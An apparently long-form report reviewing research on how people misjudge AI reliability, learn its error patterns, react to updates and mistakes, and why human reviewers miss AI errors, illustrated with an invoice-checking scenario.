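People can get worse results from one model than from another, even if it matches or beats the other at every task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second also answers every question on multivariable calculus, but none on simpler single-variable calculus. After a short trial, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, and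 it makes no mistakes. The user sees the second model solve the advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

The researchers then studied how people generalise from one answer to another. In their survey, participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change people's estimates for the second. When people did generalise, the pattern was regular enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would change people's estimates.

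Vafa and colleagues used that small model to estimate what people would expect of eight real models, and compared the estimates with the models' actual answers. They scored each answer as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the estimated belief that the answer would be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The score is high when people expect the correct answers and doubt the wrong ones. Setting α to 1 describes a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. Setting it to 99 describes one who insists on being 99% sure.

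On a rescaled range of 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored best for the first kind of user, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For the cautious user, Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379. GPT-4 made fewer errors, but people would have been less likely to doubt the answers it got wrong.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests, because all eight scores for the cautious user lie within 0.013 of one another, they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are estimates. The calculus example does not depend on these numbers, and it is realistic because current models have uneven abilities. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which strong results on standard tests lead practitioners to expect the same gains on work that nobody has tested.

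### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Many office decisions, such as how large a refund to offer or how much risk to accept, have no single right answer. A manager who hands them to an AI needs to know how it will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an online laboratory experiment from January 2025 that tested whether people can predict an AI's choices. The 300 participants made nine choices involving money, risk, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and could earn a bonus for coming close to GPT-4o's average choice.

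| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 staked on a risky bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. A separate group, who predicted other people's choices, projected only slightly more. Participants with more experience of generative AI did not clearly project less or predict better.

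GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, so the gap between its choices and people's may be different today. People's tendency to expect an AI to share their preferences is more likely to persist, because it does not depend on what the AI chooses. If a generous manager and a strict one hand refund decisions to the same AI, and each expects it to decide as they would, at least one will be wrong.

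He and colleagues also show that improving an AI can leave its users worse off. Suppose an employee who decides a case without looking into it loses 1 on average. The AI's choices are off by 2.1, and the loss is the square of that, 4.41. The employee anticipates only half of the AI's bias, so expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and rightly keeps the decision. An update then reduces the bias to 1.9. The true loss is still 3.61, but the employee now expects 0.95², or 0.90, and will hand the case over whenever the effort of looking into it would be a bigger loss than that. The employee then loses 3.61 instead of at most 1.

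### Expectations that come from machines

People think of an AI partly as a kind of person and partly as a machine. Participants in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) described AI as literal-minded and assumed it had a perfect memory because it is a machine. Many also assumed its wrong answers were accurate. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), people explained a long project differently to an AI than to a human expert. They gave the AI long lists of sources that they would have cut for a colleague, whose attention they wanted to spare, and some assumed the AI knew less about the subject.

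People also expect an AI to save more time than a clever human helper would. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants predicted that AI would speed up 18 of 24 everyday tasks, and that a highly intelligent person's help would speed up only 5. AI made a significant difference on 3. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no time on easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected AI to cut their mental effort by about 35%, which was also too optimistic. A manager with such expectations may leave too little time for checking, especially on simple work.

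### Easy errors that did not put people off

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that errors on easy tasks put people off using AI more than errors on hard ones. Such a difference would be expected if human projection governs how people use AI. The study's 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

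More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but the adjusted difference of about 1 cent was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' expectations of how useful AI in general would be more than errors on hard ones, and this difference was small but statistically significant.

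This conflicts less with the mathematics experiment than it seems to, because Anthis and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies that failing an easy problem lowers the expected chance of success by about 5 points more than failing a hard one, which is worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents, and their estimate of 1 cent has a standard error of about the same size. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and a seven-part diagram may not be much harder than a three-part one.

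Averaging may also have hidden an effect. Each participant bid on eight diagrams, from easy to hard. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving the average almost unchanged. That person would have learned the tool's pattern of errors, which is the opposite of projecting.

Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation, which separates alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is of that pattern. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it has superhuman arithmetic and no other abilities, because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the tasks roughly in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and then a summary of the results.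 Errors on easy diagrams went against expectations, but their pattern was probably as easy to see as the pattern of errors on hard ones.

This fits most of the other evidence. Participants who saw a single mathematics answer or two useless replies about parenting had little chance to find a pattern, so they relied on what they knew about people. The experiment with Morgan fits less well, because participants saw up to 60 results, with the two kinds of problem in different colours, and a third still gave the AI every problem. However, they saw the problems in random order, and the mistake had little consequence for them.

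Familiarity with AI may matter too. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than frequent readers who had seen the same five easy errors. Frequent readers may already have known that AI fails at simple things. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, and only among participants who saw five errors, so it needs repeating. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that experience made little difference, although their participants were predicting preferences, not errors.

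Anthis and colleagues propose a direct test in which some participants see errors linked to an obvious feature of the task, while others see errors that are linked to an obscure feature or occur at random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than a surprising one. They also suggest telling some participants the pattern, and Dreyfuss and Raux think simple notices about where an AI does well or badly could improve expectations. At the invoice desk, such a notice might warn the supervisor on the first day about one supplier's layout. To write it, the company would first have to test the AI on its own invoices.

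## How trust changes as staff gain experience

If the company does not test the AI on its own invoices, the supervisor has to learn from the work itself what kinds of errors the AI makes. This is slow when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 entries contain errors, and she closely reads 500 entries chosen at random. She can expect to find two or three errors, which is too few to tell whether they tend to come from one supplier or currency.

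### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains mathematically why average quality is a poor guide to an uneven tool. In the model, every task is a point on a line, and similar tasks lie close together. The AI knows the right answer at some points, which lie scattered at random. Between two known points it estimates the answer from its neighbours. At a distance a from one known point and b from the other, its expected squared error is

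error = a × b / (a + b)

The AI's error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap between known points. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6. The user knows how good the AI is on average but cannot see where the gaps are.

Gans compares this to a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Likewise, a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap between known points, because long gaps take up more of the line.

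Suppose the walker can tolerate an average of 6 metres. The engineer's figure suggests that the bridge is safe enough, but the walker should refuse to cross. The same applies to adopting an AI blind, which means using it for every task without knowing where it is reliable. When known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ. The average error is a sixth of that, so blind adoption pays only if

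q ≥ 1/(3λ)

where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to correct.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the walker can now cross. But the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones and make up 80% of the distance. In this model, a better AI makes smaller errors everywhere, but they are as unevenly spread as before. A developer who knew where the gaps were could instead add one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span. That would bring the walker's average to 3.6 metres, nearly as good as doubling, with half as many new pylons.

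Gans uses the paradox to explain why managers and staff may disagree about an AI. A manager who relies on a test with one question per topic sees something like the engineer's average, while staff experience the walker's. For some levels of quality, the test results support adoption even though blind use makes the staff's work worse. This disagreement depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. If most of a company's work is common and the developer covered it well, staff will spend more time on the short spans and the disagreement may disappear. A trial on a random sample of the company's own work avoids the problem because it measures the walker's average directly.

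### What a user gains by seeing the gaps

In Gans's model, doing a task without the AI is worth 0. With a tolerance of 6 metres, using the AI in a span of X metres is worth 1 − X/6 on average, which is 0.67 on a short span and −0.33 on a long one. If 20% of tasks fall in short spans and 80% in long ones, a user who can't see the spans and uses the AI for every task averages 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 = −0.13 per task. A user who can see the spans uses the AI only on the short ones and gains an average of 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13 per task. Gans proves that such a user always gains something, however sparse the known points are, because some tasks always lie close to a known point.

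Few users can see an AI's reliability so clearly, so they have to learn it. Gans imagines a very systematic learner, who checks the AI's output on one task after another, always picks the task whose reliability is most uncertain, and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. After t checks, the uncertainty about the least familiar task is at most

4σ²γ / (t − t₀)

where σ² is the noise in a single check, t₀ is the number of checks needed to bring the uncertainty down to that noise, and γ is the most that t checks could reveal about the whole pattern. The more ways in which tasks can differ, the faster γ grows and the slower the uncertainty falls. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving this limit takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect and 8 times as many if they differ in six. Staff should therefore learn faster on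 standard forms than on open-ended research. Gans calls the result a "speed limit", although strictly it limits how much uncertainty a systematic learner can be left with and does not prove that nobody could learn faster.

Most staff will learn more slowly than this, because they have work to finish and avoid tasks on which they expect the AI to fail. Gans shows that avoiding these tasks creates a trap. Suppose the supervisor sees a few errors on foreign-currency invoices and has a clerk enter all such invoices by hand. She then gets no more evidence about how the AI handles them, so she won't find out if a later version does them perfectly. She may still notice an improvement on similar invoices that the AI handles, and become willing to try it on foreign-currency invoices again. A supervisor who approves entries without reading them gets no feedback either.

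### Losing trust after an error

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes predate current AI. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that used simple statistical models. In the first, 361 participants forecast how well business-school applicants later did, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Before choosing, some saw the model's results on 15 applicants, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither.

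People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on this task and 90–97% more on a task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that tested this. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and a person's results had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it every time, but seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one study.

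Some of this loss of confidence may have been reasonable. The model's forecasts for applicants were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants may have expected better. But those who had seen its results were about equally confident in the model and the person, and most still chose the person. They also had to choose one or the other for every forecast. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it slightly. A supervisor who can correct an AI's entries may therefore be more forgiving than Dietvorst and colleagues' participants.

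People can also react too weakly to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, with 50 cents at stake, a tool that failed five times in ten should have been worth 20 cents less than one that failed once in ten. Participants bid only 6 cents less on average. Success also depended on the instructions participants gave the tool, which may explain part of this gap.

Trust also depends on how severe an error is. The University at Buffalo (2025) reported a study in which more than 300 working adults imagined relying on an AI at work. They tended to forgive minor errors, especially if the researchers had described the AI as highly competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply whatever the description. Although the scenarios were imagined, the results suggest that staff may struggle to calibrate their trust after a serious mistake, because a single mistake shows how much harm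 an error can do but is little evidence of how often the AI makes them.

Errors that an AI makes with high confidence do lasting damage to users' trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 made-up questions correctly. The AI's stated confidence was normally a useful guide, but for one group it gave five confident wrong answers after the tenth question. That group went on to bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group that did not see these errors, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Correct answers given with low confidence did less harm.

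In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. After nine of them, participants judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% after that. Their bets barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, and stayed below the 6.8 cents bet by people who had seen no confident errors. They had largely relearned when to believe the AI but were still reluctant to stake money on it. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it is unclear how long the effect would last in an office.

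### Repairing trust

Most of the evidence on repairing trust comes from robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on two construction tasks. When the robot delivered materials successfully, their average trust score rose from 65.3 to 76.5. A failure then lowered the score to 57.0, and an apology with a sad face raised it to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On the other task, an apology recovered 38% of the loss.

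Apologies seem to work less well when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and cites an experiment with repeated failures in which none of them fully restored trust. According to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

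An apology does not make the AI's next output more likely to be right. If the AI still has the same fault, staff who trust it again after an apology may judge its reliability less accurately than those who stayed wary. An office AI that apologises fluently could therefore do harm. Staff would benefit more from learning which cases the fault affects and whether anyone has fixed it.

### Teaching staff where an AI fails

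Companies could shorten the learning period by telling staff about an AI's weak points. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide which weak points are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a group of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in that group divided by the number of right ones. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in a month, and 30 of them are on the 200 invoices from one supplier. Coverage is 30/50, or 60%, and the error ratio is 30/170, or 0.18. A warning about this supplier would be useful. A warning about "complicated invoices" might cover more errors but would also make the supervisor check many correct entries.

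Stringham and colleagues then tested whether such warnings help. Their 20 participants decided whether they would use an AI for each of 20 questions, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and decided again. Eighteen participants became better at predicting its failures. An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in how many questions they answered correctly with the AI's help. Both results can be true because someone can know that the AI will probably be wrong without knowing the right answer. At work, a reviewer who recognises a doubtful entry can at least look it up or ask a colleague.

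After the training, participants' accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied warnings to questions that the warnings did not cover. The study was small, had no untrained comparison group and used the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It also used GPT-3.5, which is long outdated.

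As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach staff. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. They found one such skill for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A company could also teach staff about skills with lower error rates, but staff would then have more warnings to remember and more false alarms.

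Practice can also help, at least when people find out immediately whether the AI was right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built an online game in which players accept or reject an AI's decisions and immediately see the result. Players learned the AI's error pattern more easily when it involved few features and had no random exceptions. Learning is harder at an invoice desk, because the company may not hear about a wrong payment until weeks later, and an overpaid supplier may never mention it.

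### When an update changes the errors

When a developer updates an AI, what staff have learned about it may no longer be true. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so she now trusts it on the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

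One experiment used a game to test how updating an AI affects the people who rely on it. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct decision, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players' AI was updated to 85% accuracy. Players did better than those without an update if the new AI made no new errors, for example if it had failed on all blue squares and now failed only on small ones. They did worse than those without an update if the new AI failed on different objects, even though it was also 85% accurate.

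Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the researchers' tests on real data, the score fell as low as 0.40 for a system that predicted deaths in hospital. The old versions were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, so these updates were more drastic than most. The researchers also showed that developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors during training, with little loss of accuracy up to a point.

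Language models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small, openly available models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main updates, but every new version failed on some tasks that the old one had done correctly. For example, one old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those.

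It was hard to predict which answers would get worse. On multiple-choice questions, they were mostly ones the old version had been unsure about, but this was much less true of programming. The study covers models from 2023 to 2025 that answered without a separate reasoning step, so current frontier models may behave differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a similar problem in office-like work, where models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. It reports a regression rate of 22.6% for one update, counting judgements that had matched a human's and no longer did. Detailed scoring guides usually led to more of these regressions than simpler instructions.

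These results contradict the assumption in Gans's model that an update never makes the AI worse at any task. Under that assumption, staff who keep their old habits miss some improvements but stay safe. If updates also introduce errors, old habits can be dangerous, and caution with a new version is reasonable until someone has tested it. In Sheng and Lu's five main pairs, the new version came out two to seven months after the old one, which leaves staff little time to learn a pattern of rare errors before it changes.

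Staff may not notice when an update makes an AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after such an update. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. Such a notice could mislead them if it doesn't say what changed.

Suppose the supervisor at the invoice desk has learned to watch for the supplier whose invoices account for 30 of the AI's 50 monthly errors. She reads those invoices closely, catches all 30 errors, and misses the other 20. An update then fixes the AI's errors on that supplier's layout but causes new ones on credit notes, and the total falls to 35. If she keeps checking the same supplier and only glances at the rest, she could miss all 35. The number of errors reaching the company's payments would then rise from 20 to 35, even though the AI's error rate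 fell from 0.5% to 0.35%.

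## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Before the company pays an invoice, the supervisor decides how closely to read the entry, looks for particular mistakes, judges what she finds, and corrects the entry if it is wrong. An error gets through if any of these steps fails. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, she would correct only about 41% of the errors.

### Deciding whether to check

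People tend to check an AI less once it has been right for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had already done well several times. Some did this on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards, including one who found that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

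Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that this habit can make a better AI a worse partner. In the paper's model, a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate. An AI gives an indication of the candidate's quality. The recruiter can follow it at no cost, or study the application at a cost C, which always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1. Studying the application pays only if

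C < chance that the candidate is suitable < 1 − C

With C at 0.2, for example, the recruiter studies the application only when the AI's indication leaves the chance between 20% and 80%. If half of all candidates are suitable, Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions made without studying the application | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
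| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 87.5% | 74% | 3.7% |

A better AI leaves the recruiter in less doubt, so the recruiter studies fewer applications. At first, the errors that this lets through outweigh the AI's greater accuracy. The recruiter's choice is sensible, because the effort saved by skipping an application outweighs the expected harm from a mistake. But an employer who cared only about right decisions would prefer the weakest of the three AIs in the model. Real recruiters can study an application and still be wrong, so a weak AI is less attractive in practice.

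To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and select candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a nearly perfect AI, one that was right about 85% or about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

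Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about the same with the 85% AI, and about 10 seconds longer with the 75% AI. The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the better AI and about 75.4% with the worse one, and the one-point gap between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the worse AI's advantage was borderline statistically significant.

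The experiment is therefore good evidence that people look less closely when they believe an AI is better, but only weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the two descriptions not only gave different percentages but also said that one AI had been performing "very well" and the other "well". The recruiters may have reacted to those words.

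### Knowing what to look for

Reviewers who check an AI's work may check the wrong thing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect: it broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results, or 39%.

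In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
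| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures came early. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five, they had the evidence but did not see what it meant.

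Participants seldom suspected that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the other three, which they started after seeing their earlier results. They checked no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Feedback may have helped, though practice could explain some of the improvement. The overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants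 fixed 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

In simple office work, too, how often reviewers catch an error depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers marked the figure as right or wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definitions of what to count, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

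Workers also spent about the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have prompted a closer look. At the invoice desk, anyone who compares an entry with the invoice can see a swapped digit, but only someone who knows the tax rule can see that an amount should have excluded tax.

### Judging fluent text

Fluent, confident prose makes a language model's errors hard to detect, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. This could plausibly worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested the idea directly.

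Fluent writing may make the problem worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people also follow wrong advice that contains no prose. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category suggested by a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Black Box Warning* cites an older example from heart monitoring, where clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

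Wrong advice from a language model misleads even doctors with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could all consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but half of them received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

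NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that compared physicians offered bad AI advice with physicians offered good advice. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably larger than the overall 14 points. The trial had no group without AI, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

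Reviewers miss AI errors partly because they can't tell which advice to doubt. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, generated by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

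Reviewers can miss an AI's error even when the AI cites sources they can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then again with an AI's answer and its sources, and said whether the sources supported that answer. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the AI.

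It was usually sensible to trust an answer more when a source seemed to support it. The AI was right on 93% of questions when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, and on 66% when they did not. The risk is that a genuine source can seem to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more persuasive for other reasons.

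Some experiments find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in the subject. Staff who will bear the consequences of a mistake may therefore review better than laboratory figures suggest. The physicians who followed planted errors were also experts, but their patients were fictitious.

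### Finding rare errors

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most offices. Beck and colleagues planted errors in four of the seven tables they scored, and three of the six cases given to the physicians in Pakistan contained errors. The AI at the invoice desk, by contrast, makes one error in 200 entries.

People who search images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Airport security and cancer screening both involve searches of this kind.

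People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target, which makes some sense. Suppose an invoice entry looks suspicious to the supervisor, and wrong entries look suspicious to her ten times as often as right ones. When the clerk made errors on 2% of invoices, the odds that an entry was wrong were 1 to 49. Her suspicion raised them to 10 to 49, a chance of about 17%. The AI makes errors on only 0.5% of invoices, so the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 10 to 199, or about 5%. About 19 out of 20 of her suspicions are now false alarms. If she responds by ignoring them, she will miss errors that she would have caught in the clerk's work.

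It is still uncertain whether the effect holds for AI-written work, because none of these experiments on AI output compared rare errors with common ones over a long run. Two of them give conflicting hints. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the others, but this made no difference to how well the workers judged the next seven. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. When a task without errors came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success can make people less vigilant, but only six participants met the second sequence, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

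The effect is most likely to carry over to work that resembles visual search, such as comparing an entry with an invoice. It is less likely to carry over to checking whether a contract summary leaves out something important, because a reviewer can't find an omission by scanning the summary, however alert they are.

### Accepting the effort of correction

A reviewer who suspects an error still has to act on it, and approving is usually quicker. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half the workers in their study to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

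Workers who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also changed fewer figures that had been right, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not an objection was justified.

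When most of an AI's output is right, a reviewer who is reluctant to object avoids many more needless changes than she misses errors. Suppose a supervisor checks 10,000 entries a month, 50 of which are wrong. If she becomes one percentage point less likely to object to any entry, she will make about 100 fewer needless changes a month and miss, on average, one more error every two months. She would save a lot of work, and the company might not notice the loss until one of the missed errors turned out to be large.

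Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, fewer than half of the workers had answered the questions about attitudes, and scepticism may go together with other traits, so making staff more sceptical of AI would not necessarily make them better reviewers. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

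### When the AI alone would do better

Reviewers' inattention matters less if they were not improving the result in the first place, an objection Collins raises to the recruiter experiment. Recruiters with the better AI were right about 74% of the time, but that AI alone was right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the worse AI did about as well as that AI did alone. On these figures, recruiters with the better AI would have made better decisions by accepting everything it recommended. Collins concludes that organisations should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

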